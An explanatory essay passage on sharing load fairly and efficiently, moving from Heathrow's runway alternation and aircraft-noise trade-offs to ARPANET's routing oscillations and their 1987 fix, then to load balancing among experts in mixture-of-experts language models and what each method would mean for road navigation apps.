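London's Heathrow Airport shares noise out over time. It has two parallel runways and handles about 650 landings a day. When the wind is from the west, as it is roughly 70 per cent of the time, aircraft come in over London. They land on one runway from early morning until 3 p.m. and on the other until late evening, and the order reverses every week. Someone living under the southern approach might hear a landing every 90 seconds in the morning one week, and hardly any until mid-afternoon the next.

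Heathrow has alternated its two runways between landings and take-offs since the 1970s. This reduces the airport's capacity, because the runways could handle more flights if each took both landings and take-offs. Controllers can suspend the alternation to clear delays.

The system doesn't work fully when the wind is from the east. Under an agreement from the 1950s, aircraft avoided taking off towards the village of Cranford, just beyond the northern runway. Most departures therefore used the southern runway and most landings the northern one, so people west of the airport got little relief from noise throughout the day. The government ended the agreement in 2009, but by 2025 Heathrow had still not built the taxiways it needed to alternate runways in both directions.

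### Whether to concentrate, spread, rotate or compensate

The best argument for concentrating flights is that spreading them out can leave more people highly annoyed, because halving the number of flights lowers the average noise level by only 3 decibels. Suppose a flight path exposes the 1,000 people in the truck example to an average of 60 decibels, and the other 1,100 hear no aircraft. Based on the midpoints of the FAA's 2021 survey, about 490 people are highly annoyed. If the airport splits the flights evenly, both groups get 57 decibels, and about 39 per cent of the 2,100 people, or some 820, are highly annoyed. That is an increase of two-thirds, compared with the 5 per cent rise in total harm from splitting the trucks evenly.

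The first group also benefits less than halving its flights might suggest, since about 390 of its members are still highly annoyed. But this estimate is based on average noise, so it has the same faults as that measure. It counts someone barely annoyed enough to qualify the same as someone who can't sleep, and the survey can't show how either would react to a sudden change.

Concentration also has practical advantages. A stable, narrow path lets a city keep new housing away from it, as Phoenix did, and lets buyers find out how much aircraft noise to expect. Dispersal would bring noise to people who may have chosen their homes because no aircraft passed over. The argument for dispersal is that nobody should have to bear nearly all the noise from an airport that a whole region uses. Residents in Boston saw the loss of the old spread as unfair for this reason, and asked for a return to the dispersal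 that imprecise navigation had provided by accident.

Rotation gives each group predictable quiet, which dispersal doesn't. The FAA's formula doesn't measure this benefit. If two groups take turns with 120 flights a day, each averages 60 over the year and gets the same score as if 60 aircraft passed every day. A city considering rotation would need to count quiet days or hours separately. It would also need at least two safe routes, and Boston had trouble finding a second one. If the second route crosses far more homes, equal turns may do more harm than the fairness justifies.

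Compensation lets an airport keep the route with the lowest total harm and pay the people underneath. Concentrating flights means fewer homes need payment. New York similarly set aside money for districts where its congestion charge might increase truck traffic. US soundproofing programmes, however, generally serve homes where average noise is at least 65 decibels, so the household with 240 flights a day in the earlier table would probably get nothing. Soundproofing also doesn't reduce noise in gardens or parks. Cash would let residents decide for themselves, but someone has to set the amount, and a payment to the owner of a rented house may not reach the tenant who hears the aircraft.

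## Load balancing in ARPANET and in mixture-of-experts models

Engineers can move load around a computer system without disturbing a neighbourhood, but load can still pile up on one component. On ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, traffic swung from link to link because every node reacted to the same report. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a few parts of the model can end up doing most of the work and continue to do so.

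### Routing by measured delay

ARPANET carried data in packets, small blocks that travelled between switching computers called nodes. Each node chose the next link for every packet to minimise that packet's delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes two earlier methods. In the first, from 1969, nodes estimated the delay on a link from the length of its queue at a single instant. Queues changed so fast that these estimates were poor, and packets sometimes went round in loops.

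From May 1979, each ARPANET node timed the packets on its outgoing links and averaged the delay over ten seconds. If the average had changed enough, the node reported it to all the others. Every node then ran a shortest-path program on a map of the whole network, using the reported delays as the lengths of the links.

This worked well in light traffic, because most of the delay came from the length and speed of the line, so the delay over the last ten seconds was a good guide to the next ten. In heavy traffic, most of the delay came from queues, which depended on how the nodes responded to the report.

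Suppose two regions are connected only by links A and B. Each link can send 100 packets a second, and 90 packets a second need to cross. In a standard queueing model, which Khanna and Zinky also use, the average delay on a link is

1 / (100 − packets per second) seconds

so an almost empty link takes 10 milliseconds and a link with 90 packets a second takes 100.

| Ten-second period | Packets a second on A | Packets a second on B | Delay on A | Delay on B |
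|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 90 | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| Second | 90 | 0 | 100 ms | 10 ms |
| Third | 0 | 90 | 10 ms | 100 ms |
| With an even split | 45 | 45 | 18 ms | 18 ms |

After the first period, every node learns that A is idle and switches to it. After the second, every node learns that A is slow and B is idle, and they all switch back. Every packet takes 100 milliseconds when 18 is possible. If 120 packets a second need to cross, they overload whichever link is in use, although the two together could carry 200.

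The swings also sent some packets on needlessly long routes, and queues on the overloaded link could spread to other parts of the network. Because the measured delays kept changing sharply, the nodes used more link capacity to send reports and spent more time recalculating routes.

Khanna and Zinky blame three features of the method. First, it could exaggerate the cost of a busy link, making it up to 20 times that of a quiet link of the same speed, or 127 times if the busy link was also a slower type of line. Second, nothing limited how much a link's cost could change from one report to the next. Third, all the nodes changed their routes at nearly the same moment, because reports crossed the network quickly and the nodes gave them high priority.

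### The 1987 revision

In July 1987 the engineers changed how each node turned its measurements into a reported cost, but did not change the route program. Each node now estimated how full a link was and averaged that estimate with the previous average. If a link went from empty to full, the average rose to 50 per cent, then 75, then 87.5.

The reported cost of a standard line stayed at 30 units until the line was half full, then rose steadily to a maximum of 90. A full line therefore cost at most as much as three quiet ones, so no packet would take more than two extra links to avoid it. Each report could change the cost by only a little over 15 units, about half the cost of a quiet line.

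Suppose link A is full with 100 packets a second. Of these, 20 have another route that is one link longer, 30 have one that is two links longer, and the other 50 would need at least three extra links. Under the old method, A's reported cost could be 20 times that of a quiet link, and all 100 would leave. Under the new method, if the cost can rise by at most 16 units per report, A's goes from 30 to 46 and then to 62. At 62, a route one link longer has a lower cost than A, so 20 packets a second leave. A is then 80 per cent full, which corresponds to a cost of 66. That is high enough to keep those 20 away but too low to divert any others.

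This relies on routes having alternatives of different lengths. If every route were exactly as long over B as over A, a one-unit difference in cost would still move all the traffic. Khanna and Zinky reduced such ties by making the largest permitted fall in cost one unit smaller than the largest permitted rise, so the costs of similar links diverged over time. They also gave a newly opened link the highest cost at first, so traffic moved onto it gradually.

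The revision dropped the goal of finding the quickest path for every packet. Khanna and Zinky wrote that routing under heavy load should "give the average route a good path". Google's penalty on congested road segments is based on the same idea.

The table compares peak hours before and after the change.

| Measure | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 366 kilobits a second | 414 kilobits a second |
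| Round-trip delay | 635 ms | 339 ms |
| Links on the average route | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Links on the shortest possible route | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Time between reports from a node | 22 seconds | 26 seconds |

Delay fell by 47 per cent while traffic rose by 13 per cent. Part of the fall was luck, because data had shorter distances to travel in August. If delay is proportional to the length of the shortest possible route, the shorter distances alone would have cut it to about 519 milliseconds. The remaining fall, to 339 milliseconds, is 35 per cent. There was no similar network without the change to compare against, but the number of packets lost to congestion dropped sharply just after the installation, which is hard to explain without the change. Khanna and Zinky estimate that the revision raised the network's effective capacity by 25 per cent.

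### How a few experts take over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. This lets developers build a much larger model without much more computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only some of them for any one token.

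Training adjusts the router and the experts together to predict text better. Nothing in that objective requires the router to use all the experts, and Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that a router left alone tends to settle on the same few. They call the imbalance "self-reinforcing". An expert that happens to score slightly higher at the start gets more tokens, so it improves faster than the others, and experts that get no tokens don't improve at all. The router then sends even more tokens to the expert that has improved.

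A made-up rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose two equally promising experts start with 55 and 45 per cent of the tokens, and the ratio between their shares is squared after each round of training. Over five rounds, the first expert's share rises from 55 per cent to 60, 69, 83, 96 and then 99.8, although the second might have become just as good with the same training.

Shazeer and colleagues measured the harm from uneven load in a model with 256 experts, four of which processed each token. They scored the model by perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next word. A perplexity of 40 is like guessing among 40 equally likely words, so lower is better. Without load balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and handled about 28 per cent of all tokens, and perplexity was 39.8. With balancing, the busiest expert had between 1.07 and 1.47 times the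 average load, and perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7.

In the same experiments, a balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so the extra 224 experts in the unbalanced model had added almost nothing.

Uneven load also slows computation. Developers usually place experts on different processors, and a layer isn't finished until the busiest processor is. Suppose four processors each hold one expert and handle 1,000 tokens a second, and 4,000 tokens arrive. An even split takes one second, but if one expert gets 2,800 tokens, the layer takes 2.8 seconds and the other processors sit idle for most of that time. The developer ends up with slower training and memory full of little-used experts.

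### A price on uneven load

The usual guard adds a second term to the objective. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use, the term is

α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, P is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets how much balance matters compared with predicting text. With four experts, ignoring α:

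| Shares of the four experts (f and P equal) | Balancing term |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 × 1² = 4 |

The formula uses both f and P because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. A token either goes to an expert or doesn't, so f moves in jumps, while P can change gradually. Like a toll that rises with traffic, the term adds α · N · f to the loss per unit of P, so in the middle row the penalty for raising P is seven times as large for the busiest expert as for any other.

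Like a toll, the balancing penalty can be outweighed. Fedus and colleagues set its weight, α, to 0.01 after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. At 0.01, moving from complete collapse to an even split lowers the penalty by 0.03. If sending everything to one expert improved the prediction score by more than that, training would still favour collapse.

The term is also only a proxy for even load. If the router gives each of four experts a probability of almost exactly 25 per cent but always slightly prefers the first, every token goes to the first expert and the term is still about 1. This shouldn't last, because training then lowers that expert's probability until another overtakes it. Still, a developer who wants to know the load has to count tokens. Shazeer and colleagues had met a similar problem. Their first balancing term equalised the total weight given to each expert, but one expert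 could reach that total with a few heavily weighted tokens and another with many lightly weighted ones, so they added a second term for the number of tokens.

### Capacity limits

A price makes overload less likely, and a capacity limit rules it out. Fedus and colleagues set each expert's capacity at

(tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

A batch is the group of tokens that the model processes together. With 1,200 tokens in the batch, four experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can take 375 tokens. If the router picks the first expert for 600 tokens, the 225 over the limit skip the layer and continue to the next one unchanged. The limit protects the processor, but nearly a fifth of the tokens miss a step of the computation even though the other experts have room. Some systems send the overflow to the next-best expert instead.

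When Fedus and colleagues combined the limit with the balancing term, usually fewer than 1 per cent of tokens overflowed. They also compared capacity factors in a model with 128 experts, measuring quality by a prediction score after 100,000 training steps. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Capacity factor | Training examples a second | Quality | Hours to reach a set quality |
|---|---|---|---|
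| 2.0 | 860 | −1.554 | 72.8 |
| 1.25 | 910 | −1.553 | 65.0 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | −1.561 | 62.8 |

The tightest limit gave slightly worse quality per step but reached the target soonest, because it left the least capacity idle. Newer software can process uneven batches without dropping anything. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found in *Slicing and Dicing* that avoiding drops gave a small but consistent gain in quality, except with 1,024 experts, where the two methods did about equally well.

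### DeepSeek's adjustable bias

The balancing term changes what the model learns, since every training step now partly serves even load instead of better prediction. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, propose a method that leaves the objective alone. Each expert gets a bias, a number that the router adds to its score when choosing experts. After each batch, a program counts the tokens and updates the bias:

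new bias = old bias + u if the expert had less than the average load, or − u if it had more

Suppose a token scores 0.60 for a busy expert and 0.55 for a quiet one, and u is 0.001. Each batch lowers the busy expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the quiet one's by the same amount, so the gap closes by 0.002. After 26 batches, the token goes to the quiet expert. Tokens with a larger gap between the two scores still go to the busy expert, just as ARPANET packets with no good alternative stayed on the busy link. The bias affects only the choice of expert, so the model still weights the quiet expert's output by its original score of 0.55.

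The table compares this method with a balancing term in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, balancing term | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion, bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion, balancing term | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion, bias | 7.92 | 4% |

Perplexity improves by less than 1 per cent. Balance improves much more, but Wang and colleagues had set α at 0.001 in the comparison models, a tenth of the value in *Switch Transformers*, because a higher value hurt quality. A higher α would have made the difference in balance smaller and the difference in perplexity larger.

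Step size matters, as it did on ARPANET. With u at 0.0001, the biases took too long to even out the load, while at 0.01 they fluctuated late in training and made the balance worse. The program uses token counts from the previous batch, which are always slightly out of date, so large corrections overshoot. Li and colleagues found that even a step of 0.001 could damage quality in models with 512 experts or more, perhaps because it was too coarse.

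Later developers have added safeguards to the method. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a small balancing term alongside the bias to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule didn't keep the load well balanced in a model trained on brain scans. Its version makes larger corrections for larger errors and caps the size of any bias, much as the 1987 revision capped the cost of a link.

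### What balancing costs in quality

Load balancing can make a model worse if the program measures balance over too little text. To train a large model, developers divide each batch among many processors, and common software calculated the balancing term separately on each. A processor may hold only a few passages, often all on one subject. If they are all computer code, the term pushes the router to spread code evenly over every expert, so no expert can specialise in it.

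*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, combined the counts from many processors before calculating the term. An expert could then take a large share of the code if it took less of something else. GSM8k in the table is a maths test scored out of 100.

| Model size | Perplexity, balance over 4 to 16 passages | Perplexity, balance over 128 or more | GSM8k score, before and after |
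|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 7.347 | 7.198 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 5.778 | 5.603 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 5.862 | 5.779 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The test scores are noisy. The smallest model scored 28.8 on GSM8k when balanced over 128 passages but 25.4 over 512. Perplexity is steadier, and it improved at every model size. Many experts now each handled more than 20 per cent of the mathematical text, whereas none had reached 15 per cent on mathematics or code before.

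Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, Qiu and colleagues calculated balance over a small random sample of the whole batch, which had as few tokens as one processor's share but all the variety of the batch. Perplexity was 8.041, compared with 8.038 for the full batch and 8.167 for one processor's passages, so the improvement came almost entirely from variety rather than the number of tokens. In the second, they weakened the balancing term but still calculated balance over one processor's passages, and perplexity fell only to 8.154 at best.

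Switching to the wider count after a tenth of the training steps gave only about 54 per cent of the improvement from using it throughout. Early routing decisions are evidently hard to undo, as one would expect if experts improve with use.

The wider count slows training because it allows uneven load on individual processors. Each training step of the largest model took 5.8 per cent longer. Adding back a very weak local term cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent but gave up a little of the gain in perplexity. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model may need some experts to do more than others, while the hardware runs best when they all do the same amount of work.

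By 2026, well-known models used both of the less restrictive methods. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances load over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use adjustable biases.

Recent results differ on how much balancing harms performance. Li and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and found that the balancing settings mattered little within a sensible range. The weakest setting, with α at 0.0001 and no bias, did worst. This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, because Li's team varied the strength of balancing, not how much text the count covered.

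*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tests a much simpler problem in which the researchers knew the right answer. They trained 16 experts on data that needed fewer. Without balancing, the trained models used the equivalent of 6.09 experts on an evenly mixed dataset and 3.82 on an uneven one, both almost exactly right. A penalty for uneven use could make training fail more often, even on the even mixture, perhaps because it pushes data towards experts that the problem doesn't need. Large language models rarely have spare experts, so the result is a reason for caution about forcing equal use, but weak evidence of how much it harms those models.

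*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can be strongly specialised and still receive equal numbers of tokens. For example, if a quarter of the text is code, one of four experts can handle all of the code and still have an equal share. But the proof shows only that such arrangements exist. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that, with real text, a stronger balancing term can harm the main task when it conflicts with specialisation.

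### Swings and lock-in

ARPANET's links and a model's experts become overloaded for nearly opposite reasons. A link gets slower as more packets use it, so it made sense to route packets away from a busy one, but the routing responded late and moved them all at once. An expert improves as it receives more tokens, which is a good reason to keep sending them there. This feedback is not among the five causes of concentration in the worked networks, where a road only gets slower as it fills.

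Because of this difference, the two problems are best measured over different periods. In the two-link example, A and B each carry an average of 45 packets a second over any 20 seconds, so a monitor that averages over a minute would report perfect balance while every packet crosses a crowded link. Expert collapse shows up however long the average, but a short average can make an expert that is rightly busy with a page of code look overloaded.

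The two systems also need different safeguards. Limiting how fast costs change damps traffic swings in ARPANET, but it would only delay a mixture-of-experts router's collapse onto a few experts. That router needs a lasting push towards the neglected experts, which the balancing term and the bias both provide.

Something like expert collapse could happen on roads if a city kept widening whichever road was busiest. Each widening would attract more cars and so justify the next, as in the example where an upgrade quadrupled a road's traffic without shortening anyone's trip. A navigation app could then favour that road even if its travel times were accurate.

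### Which guards would work on roads

Averaging and small steps should also help navigation apps, which can cause the same swings. An app can also update drivers at different times or send them different ways, because a driver's phone holds the whole route. Khanna and Zinky couldn't stagger the decisions of ARPANET's nodes, because a packet carried only its destination and each node picked the next link. If nodes had worked from different link costs, packets could have gone in circles.

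This would also help with large crowds. The 1987 revision worked best when traffic consisted of many small flows, because all the packets between two nodes took the same route at any moment. An app, however, can divide the cars leaving a stadium among several roads.

The cap on a busy link's cost would need an exception for closed roads. The cap keeps some traffic on a crowded link, which is sensible if the link is only slow. But a road blocked by fire or snow should get no traffic, and an app that raised its cost by half a step per report would keep sending cars towards it. ARPANET handled links that were down separately, by routing around them. An app would also have to exclude closed roads from its routes instead of treating them as very slow.

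Equal load is a poor target for roads. Experts in a layer are usually the same size and start out interchangeable, but a motorway and a street with a school are not. On Pigou's two roads, an equal split was best for drivers but sent too many cars past the houses. A balancing term for roads would need a different target share for each road, and somebody would have to decide how much traffic the residents of each street should put up with, which developers of language models don't have to do.

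The capacity limits used in mixture-of-experts models only partly suit roads. When a token is sent to a full expert, it skips the layer and the model loses a little accuracy. A car kept off a full road still has to wait or go another way, so a city that limits one road also needs room for the queue or a second road that can take the cars.

DeepSeek's bias would be the easiest to copy in software. An app could add a small penalty to a road whenever its traffic was above target, and reduce the penalty when traffic was below. But while a token goes wherever the router sends it, even to its second-best expert, drivers who saw that the penalised road was still quicker would take it anyway, unless the penalty were a toll they had to pay.
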